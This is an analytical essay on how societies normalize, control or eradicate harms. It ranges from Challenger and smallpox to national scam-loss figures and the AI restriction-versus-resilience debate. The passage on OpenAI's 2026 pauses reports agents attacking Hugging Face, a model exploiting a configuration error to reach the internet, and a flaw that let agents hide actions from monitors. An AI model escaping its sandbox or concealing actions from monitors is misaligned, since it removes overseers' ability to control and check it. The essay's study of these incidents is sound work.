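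The results for hot weather are less certain than those for cold, and a gloomy post is only a rough measure of harm. People who no longer find something surprising may still find it unacceptable, so the study is clearer evidence that expectations changed than that tolerance did. For AI-driven harms, a similar test would track both how often people talk about cloned voices or fake nudes and how much these harm victims. If people talked about them less but the harm didn't fall, the drop in talk wouldn't be evidence that people had adapted.

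### Normalization at NASA and in politics

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how an organization can come to treat a danger as normal. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets that the design did not allow for. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and the people responsible came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, these people mostly followed the rules and believed they were acting responsibly, but their idea of a normal flight had changed.

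A run of safe outcomes is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. If each flight with a damaged seal had a 5% chance of disaster, there would still be a 60% chance of ten safe flights in a row. An AI company whose agents slip past a safeguard ten times without doing damage could likewise wrongly conclude that these failures are safe.

In politics, attention can fade even if nobody changes their mind about what is acceptable. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs proposed an "issue-attention cycle", in which a dramatic event alerts the public to a problem that experts already knew about. People are alarmed but confident of solving it, then realise how much a solution would cost and lose interest as another issue takes over. Downs described this pattern without measuring it, and some issues don't fit it. He also noted that the institutions people create during the period of alarm usually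 survive it. Whether a response lasts may therefore depend more on the institutions people set up while they are alarmed than on how long they stay alarmed.

### Measures with an end date

Much of what governments set up in an emergency is meant to be temporary. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 were due to expire after two years, and extra staff and special budgets usually have end dates too. These limits help prevent governments from abusing emergency powers and wasting money on a crisis that has passed.

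An end date works well for a measure that removes a problem, but badly for one that only suppresses it. Health workers could stop tracing SARS contacts once the last chain of infection had ended, and the US Treasury could let its guarantee of money market funds lapse once investors had calmed down. But the British advertisements warning people that booter attacks were illegal ran for six months, and their effect disappeared soon afterwards.

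Suppose an emergency team cuts fraud by 60% while it has funding, and fraud returns to its old level as soon as the money runs out. If the team is funded for six months in every two years, fraud falls by an average of 15%. A permanent team that cuts fraud by only 20% would prevent more fraud. It might cost more in total, but it wouldn't have to hire and train new people after every scandal.

Governments can turn an emergency measure into a permanent one. American deposit insurance began in 1934 as a temporary scheme, and Congress made it permanent the following year. Governments can also replace a measure's end date with a condition, such as losses staying below some level for two years. This avoids ending the measure too early, though officials who want to keep their powers or budgets could abuse the condition.

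### What fraud reports and incident counts can show

There is little direct evidence that people have stopped responding to AI-driven harms. Most of the surveys of scams and deepfakes record what people have experienced or fear at one point in time, and don't follow the same people's precautions over several years. The signs of change that do exist mostly suggest that people are still responding. AARP found that people are getting better at recognising common scams, and complaints to the FBI have risen.

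Low reporting is easy to mistake for normalization. Few scam victims in Gallup's survey reported the crime to federal agencies. Some may see being scammed as a normal part of life, but others may be embarrassed, not know where to report it, or expect no help. A single survey can't show which explanation is right. Normalization would be more plausible if the share of scams that victims report fell year after year while losses per victim stayed the same. Researchers could then test whether a simpler reporting form or a better chance of recovering the money raised the share again.

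Reports also make it hard to know whether a harm is shrinking, because

reported cases = actual cases × share noticed × share of those reported

If the number of cases doubles while people become half as likely to report them, the number of reports stays the same, so a fading response can make a growing harm look stable. Reports can also rise just because people start looking harder. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had been doing. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number partly reflects how hard the company looked, so we can't tell from it whether such incidents were becoming more common.

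### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Reactions to incidents with AI agents did not weaken between July and September 2026, which suggests that developers were not quickly normalizing them. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to *OpenAI Suspends Training of Powerful Models for Two Weeks on Safety Grounds* (2026) in the Russian magazine Profil. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Official investigations and a shelved model release followed in the same period.

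The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after the second pause, which lasted 11 days. This pause was slightly shorter than the first, but it seems to have stopped more of the company's work, and two pauses are too few to show a trend.

A short pause is consistent with reasonable adaptation if OpenAI used the time to reduce the danger, and there is some evidence that it did. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so they might still manage it with more effort.

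Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in resuming training. During a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards. As of 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

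By late October the pause had lapsed, but some of the restrictions introduced with it remained. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* (2026) describes an offline environment in which models practise on stored copies of web pages. Monitoring also continues. In August, OpenAI estimated that it required about 20% more computing power than the monitored models used by themselves. That extra computing power is easy to justify just after an incident and harder to justify after a quiet year, even though the monitoring may be why the year was quiet.

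Three months is too short to rule out normalization, which took years with NASA's shuttle seals. But OpenAI has at least given a reason for keeping its models offline that others can check later. It based the decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and set no end date. Reconnecting the models would be reasonable adaptation if independent evaluators had confirmed that these had improved, but it would look much more like NASA's normalization if the company did it because offline training is slow and nothing has gone wrong lately.

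## Eradicate the harm or manage it

Doctors no longer vaccinate the public against smallpox because nobody can catch it. Countries with no measles of their own still vaccinate children, since a traveller could bring it back. A defence can therefore stop only if the harm is gone everywhere and can't return. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, reports definitions from a 1997 workshop that make this distinction:

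| Term | Meaning | Can the effort stop? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate effort holds a disease at a locally acceptable level | No | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of a disease | No cases in a defined area | No | Tetanus in newborns |
| Elimination of an infection | No infections in a defined area | No | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections anywhere, permanently | Yes | Smallpox |
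| Extinction | The agent no longer exists, even in laboratories | Yes | None |

### Why smallpox disappeared and polio hasn't

Dowdle lists three main signs that a disease can be eradicated: an effective intervention can interrupt its transmission, practical tests can detect infections that could spread, and the agent depends on humans, with no animal host and no way to multiply in the environment.

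Smallpox met all three conditions for eradication. *Use of 'eradication' in HIV cure-related research* mentions a vaccine that gave lifelong immunity, symptoms that were easy to see and the lack of animal hosts. Health workers could find an outbreak by looking for the rash and then vaccinate people nearby.

Polio also has a good vaccine and no animal host, but most infected people have no symptoms, so the virus can spread widely before it paralyses anyone. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can circulate where few people are immune and occasionally become dangerous again. In 2004 the eradication campaign expected to reach zero cases by about 2005. Twenty years later it had eradicated two of the three wild types but not type 1, according to *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication*.

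Besides being biologically difficult, eradication needs political commitment from beginning to end and can easily be interrupted by war, according to Dowdle. Earlier campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws failed. In 1993, an international task force assessed more than 80 infectious diseases and judged six eradicable.

### A high price paid once

The economist Scott Barrett treats eradication as an investment. Barrett, in *Eradication versus control* (2004), points out that controlling a disease costs money every year, while eradicating it ends both the disease and the cost of guarding against it. An attempt is worthwhile if

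q × B/r > E

Here q is the chance of success, B is the yearly saving once the disease is gone, r is the discount rate (how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed) and E is the extra cost of trying. Barrett puts the yearly saving from smallpox eradication at $1.35 billion. At a discount rate of 3%, all the future savings together are worth $45 billion, or 450 times the $100 million in international funding. Rich countries paid about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from poor ones, so including the rest might reduce the ratio to about 150. Even at that ratio, a 1% chance of success would have justified the attempt.

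Eradication fails if any one country fails, so the chance of success can be low. If each of 200 countries independently had a 99% chance of eliminating a disease, the chance that all of them would succeed is only 13%. Barrett therefore focuses on the place with the least favourable conditions. For polio in 2004, he thought this might be the Nigerian state of Kano.

Countries also need a reason to take part. Sometimes each country gains from eliminating a disease once it trusts the others to do the same, so they only have to coordinate. It is harder when the last country would lose by eliminating the disease even after everyone else had. Someone then has to pay or compel that country, and the World Health Organization has little power to compel anyone. Smallpox was a favourable case because eradication saved the United States alone about $150 million a year, enough to make it worthwhile for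 the US to fund the whole international effort. The campaign still struggled to raise money.

International fraud looks harder to eradicate. A country that hosts scam centres receives money from victims who live elsewhere, so its officials or businesses may lose more than they gain if the centres close. Scam centres in a single such country could target people in all the others.

Barrett also argues that permanently holding a disease just above zero is never the best policy when eradication is possible, because society would pay nearly the full cost every year without ever being able to stop. If eradication is impossible, holding the disease at that level may be the best option.

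### Applying the conditions to AI-driven harms

| | Smallpox | AI worm | Copied model weights | AI-assisted fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops it? | A vaccine with lasting immunity | Patches and isolation, until someone finds a new flaw | Nothing recalls every copy | Filters and payment checks stop some attempts |
| Can anyone find the remaining cases? | Yes, by the rash | Often, on a monitored network | Not on a private disk | Many victims never report |
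| Can it survive without a host? | Only in a laboratory | Yes, as a stored file | Yes | Yes, because anyone can try it again |

Copied weights are the least promising target for eradication because nobody has a list of the disks that hold a popular open model. Smallpox, by contrast, has stayed eradicated partly because governments know where the remaining virus is kept, in two official laboratories.

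It may still be possible to eliminate a harm locally while its source survives, as with tetanus in newborns. The bacteria live in soil worldwide, so nobody expects to get rid of them, but vaccinating mothers and keeping births clean can prevent the disease. Similarly, a school might have no fake nudes circulating among its pupils while the software remains available, but it would always have to keep working to prevent them.

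Ordinary fraud is more like diarrhoeal disease, which has many causes, so removing one leaves the others. Even a perfect way of disabling voice-cloning software would leave fraudsters with email, fake shops and their own voices.

Worms are the best candidates for elimination, because a company can clear one from its own network and keep checking for its return. Speed matters. Barrett argues for swift action against SARS on the grounds that eradicating a new disease takes fewer vaccinations than eradicating an established one. But eradicating a worm worldwide would be worthwhile only if people could then drop their defences, which they can't do if somebody might release it again from a saved copy. At a 3% discount rate, permanently ending a harm is worth about 33 times the annual savings, while a five-year absence is worth less than five times.

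### Where the target should be zero

Control, as Dowdle defines it, means reducing a problem to an acceptable level. In practice, banks accept some fraud. They could stop nearly all of it by delaying every payment for a month, but their customers wouldn't tolerate that. There is no comparable reason to accept any AI-made child abuse imagery, because nobody loses anything worthwhile when it disappears.

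Zero is a sensible aim for such images, even though eradication is implausible. Governments can outlaw them and the tools made to produce them, and platforms can remove every such image they find. Local elimination is realistic where an owner can inspect what is there, such as in an app store, on a model-hosting site or in search results.

Zero tolerance doesn't justify every measure, though. Scanning all the photos on people's phones might find more illegal images, but it would invade millions of people's privacy and flag some parents' innocent pictures. A platform also shouldn't treat an absence of reports as proof of success, because offenders may have moved somewhere it can't look.

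### What a management programme needs

People still need a plan for a harm they can't eradicate, and an endemic harm can be severe. In 1967, smallpox was endemic and, by Barrett's account, killed 1.5 to 2 million people in developing countries.

Take a country that loses $1 billion a year to scams. To manage the harm, it would need to:

- measure that baseline the same way every year, including a survey to catch scams that victims don't report;
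- set a target, such as $600 million within four years;
- fund the work permanently, so that it doesn't lapse with the emergency budget;
- decide which companies pay when their part of the defence fails;
- choose a trigger for stronger measures, such as two consecutive quarters with losses 20% above the planned path, to guard against normalization.

Liability matters because the organisation best placed to stop a scam often isn't the one that loses money. If a bank bears none of the loss, preventing £100 of fraud saves it nothing directly. If it must repay half, it has a reason to spend up to £50 preventing the same fraud. Refunds paid from general taxation would help victims just as much but wouldn't give the bank that reason.

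### Scam losses in Australia, Britain and Singapore

Three countries have made sustained national efforts against scams. None of their programmes targets AI specifically, and none of the totals separates scams that used AI. The 2024 figure for Britain and the 2025 figure for Singapore come from reported percentage changes:

| | Main measure | Earlier losses | Losses in 2025 | Latest change on a year earlier |
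|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | National Anti-Scam Centre, July 2023 | A$3.1 billion (2022) | A$2.2 billion | −17% (first quarter of 2026, one reporting channel) |
| Britain | Mandatory reimbursement, October 2024 | £484 million (2024) | £576 million | +22% (first half of 2026) |
| Singapore | Police, bank and public-education measures | S$1.1 billion (2024) | About S$0.9 billion | −18% (first half of 2026) |

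#### Australia

Australia had the largest fall in scam losses, but the timing only partly fits the work of its National Anti-Scam Centre. The centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) combines reports from five sources. Losses dropped to A$2.7 billion in 2023, when the centre existed for only half the year, and to A$2.0 billion in 2024. They then rose by 7.8% in 2025.

A worldwide decline in fraud probably doesn't explain the improvement. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while Australian scam losses fell by about 30%. The two countries collect their figures differently, so the comparison is rough.

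In 2025, combined losses to the five costliest types of scam fell by 9%, while losses to all other types rose by 50%. Fraudsters may have moved to scams that Australia was watching less closely, or organisations may have classified cases differently. One of the five data sources also stopped disclosing which banks supply its data, which makes comparison with 2024 harder.

Surveys disagree about whether scams are becoming less common in Australia. The centre cites official statistics in which about 80,000 fewer Australians experienced a scam in 2024–25 than in the previous year. But Information Age's *Scams surge as cybercrime falls* (2026) reports that the share of people hit by fraud and scams rose from 9.7% to 11.1% in a survey by the Australian Institute of Criminology. The first survey found that 2.7% of people were affected, far below the second's 11.1%, which suggests that the two count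 very different things.

Losses reported to the National Anti-Scam Centre's Scamwatch service fell by 17% in the first quarter of 2026, and losses reported to police also fell, according to the centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026). Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* (2026) suggests the improvement may not have lasted.

Australia's new liability rules can't explain the earlier fall because they weren't yet operating. Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, but over a year later the Financial Rights Legal Centre complained in *Wrong direction* (2026) that it was still "gathering dust". The government plans to complete the framework by the end of 2027. Auditors found that the Treasury had no plans to review whether it works in practice, so the government could still fail to learn from a fairly good baseline.

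#### Britain

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a domestic payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The rule assigns liability more clearly than Australia had done, but two credible sets of figures conflict on what has happened since it took effect.

Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, found that monthly losses to authorised push payment (APP) scams were about 21% lower in the policies' first year than in 2023. That reduction equals £73 million a year, compared with £44–56 million in extra costs to payment companies. Yet the banks' trade association reported that losses rose by 19% in 2025 (LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025* (2026)).

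The two counts differ mainly in how they date a scam. Frontier Economics used the date the victim sent the money, while UK Finance, the trade association, used the date the bank closed the claim. UK Finance (2026) objects that Frontier's method misses investment and romance scams that victims haven't discovered yet. But UK Finance's own method includes some payments made before the rules began, because the claims closed in 2025. Investment scams accounted for about two-thirds of the 2025 increase, which fits this explanation.

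It fits the latest figures less well. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports that cases rose by 25% in the first half of 2026. About 69% were purchase scams, in which goods or services never arrive, and most victims of these should notice long before 18 months. But the rise may already have stopped. Losses were about £317 million in the second half of 2025 (the full-year figure minus the first half) and £316 million in the first half of 2026.

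The two sets of figures also cover different payments. UK Finance's figures include international and business payments, which the reimbursement rules don't cover. If fraudsters moved to payments outside the rules, losses could fall in Frontier Economics' figures while total losses rose.

Frontier Economics had no control group, because the rules applied to every bank at once. Its best evidence that the rules helped is that losses fell most at the banks with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which had the most room to improve. That pattern could partly be chance, since a bank with an unusually bad year often does better the next. The evaluation also found that banks strengthened their controls and named the rules as an important reason, so the rules probably had some effect.

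Some people feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) saw no sign that people had become significantly less cautious. But only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so this is a weak test of whether refunds make people careless.

Banks argue that others should share the liability. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for tougher duties on social media companies and says reimbursement isn't stopping fraud. UK Finance represents the firms that currently pay, but it has a point about incentives, since 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 began online. The regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation in December 2026 on the rules.

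#### Singapore

Singapore has the clearest recent decline in scam losses, which fell by 17.9% in 2025 from the previous year's record. The Business Times' *Preventing scams can only take us so far* (2026), an opinion article, credits public education, stronger bank security, police work and the ScamShield service. Singapore used these measures together, so we can't tell from the national total which of them worked.

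According to CNA's *Overall scam cases, losses in Singapore fall in first half of 2026* (2026), scam losses in Singapore fell to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, 17.9% below the same period of 2025, and cases fell by 14.4%. But losses in the second half of 2025 must already have been roughly S$400 million, so most of the drop in losses seems to have happened by then.

Cryptocurrency losses fell by about S$49 million, more than half of the total fall of S$90 million. Better defences might explain this, but so might lower prices or less interest in buying. In a small country, a few very large thefts can also change the total noticeably.

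Scammers are also adapting. Police report that some victims now hand over cash or valuables in person, which avoids the checks on bank transfers. Chua (2026) reports in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* that eight in ten victims willingly gave scammers their money. Bank security against theft does less to protect these victims because they hand over the money themselves.

### Restrict the tools or prepare for them

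Managing fraud doesn't settle what developers should do about the next dangerous capability. On one side of the debate, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), make resilience the main goal, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that the best defences against misuse are usually outside the model. A request to a chatbot for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, but an email filter can also check the link and the sender. They also worry that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

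In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI systems. They define it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. The three kinds of intervention in their framework are avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For a cloned-voice scam, these could be a law that deters the caller, a habit of calling back to verify and a refund for the victim.

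In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the time before a new capability becomes cheap and widespread an adaptation buffer, and wants governments and companies to use it to prepare. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so the buffer may be too short for measures that require new laws or equipment.

Others want to stop the most dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that for some future models, the risks of publishing the weights may outweigh the benefits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that states should keep dangerous models and advanced chips away from terrorists, much as states guard the materials for weapons of mass destruction.

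The case for restriction is strongest before a capability is released and weak once it has spread. Restriction also does more harm the longer it lasts, because it keeps useful tools from researchers and defenders as well as from criminals. The disagreement is largely about how quickly defences can improve and how much damage a single failure would do in the meantime.

### Harms that allow no practice

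Endemic management suits fraud because fraud is frequent and each case does limited damage. A bank can try a new warning, count the losses next month and change the warning if it fails. An AI-assisted attack that killed millions of people would not allow this kind of trial and error.

A small yearly risk also accumulates. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in 50 years is

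1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

The 1% yearly risk is an invented number used to show the arithmetic, not an estimate of the danger from AI. A policy that halved it would reduce the risk over 50 years to about 22%. That would be a huge achievement, but few people would knowingly accept the remaining risk.

It would also be hard to tell whether the policy was working. The chance of going twenty years without a catastrophe would be 82% if the yearly risk were 1%, and 90% if it were 0.5%. A baseline, target and trigger help with fraud, but here there would be almost nothing to measure. Officials would have to rely on near misses, tests and independent inspections, and act before the first case.

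This objection justifies stricter limits on capabilities that could cause such a catastrophe, but one leak or one uncooperative country could defeat those limits, much as one country can defeat an eradication campaign. Supporters of resilience can also point out that some preparations, such as spare vaccine capacity or the ability to disconnect critical machinery from the internet, would help against attacks that nobody predicted.

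Smallpox has been eradicated, but governments still manage the risk that it will return. They confine the known stocks of the virus to two laboratories, and several countries stockpile vaccine in case it gets out or someone makes it again.
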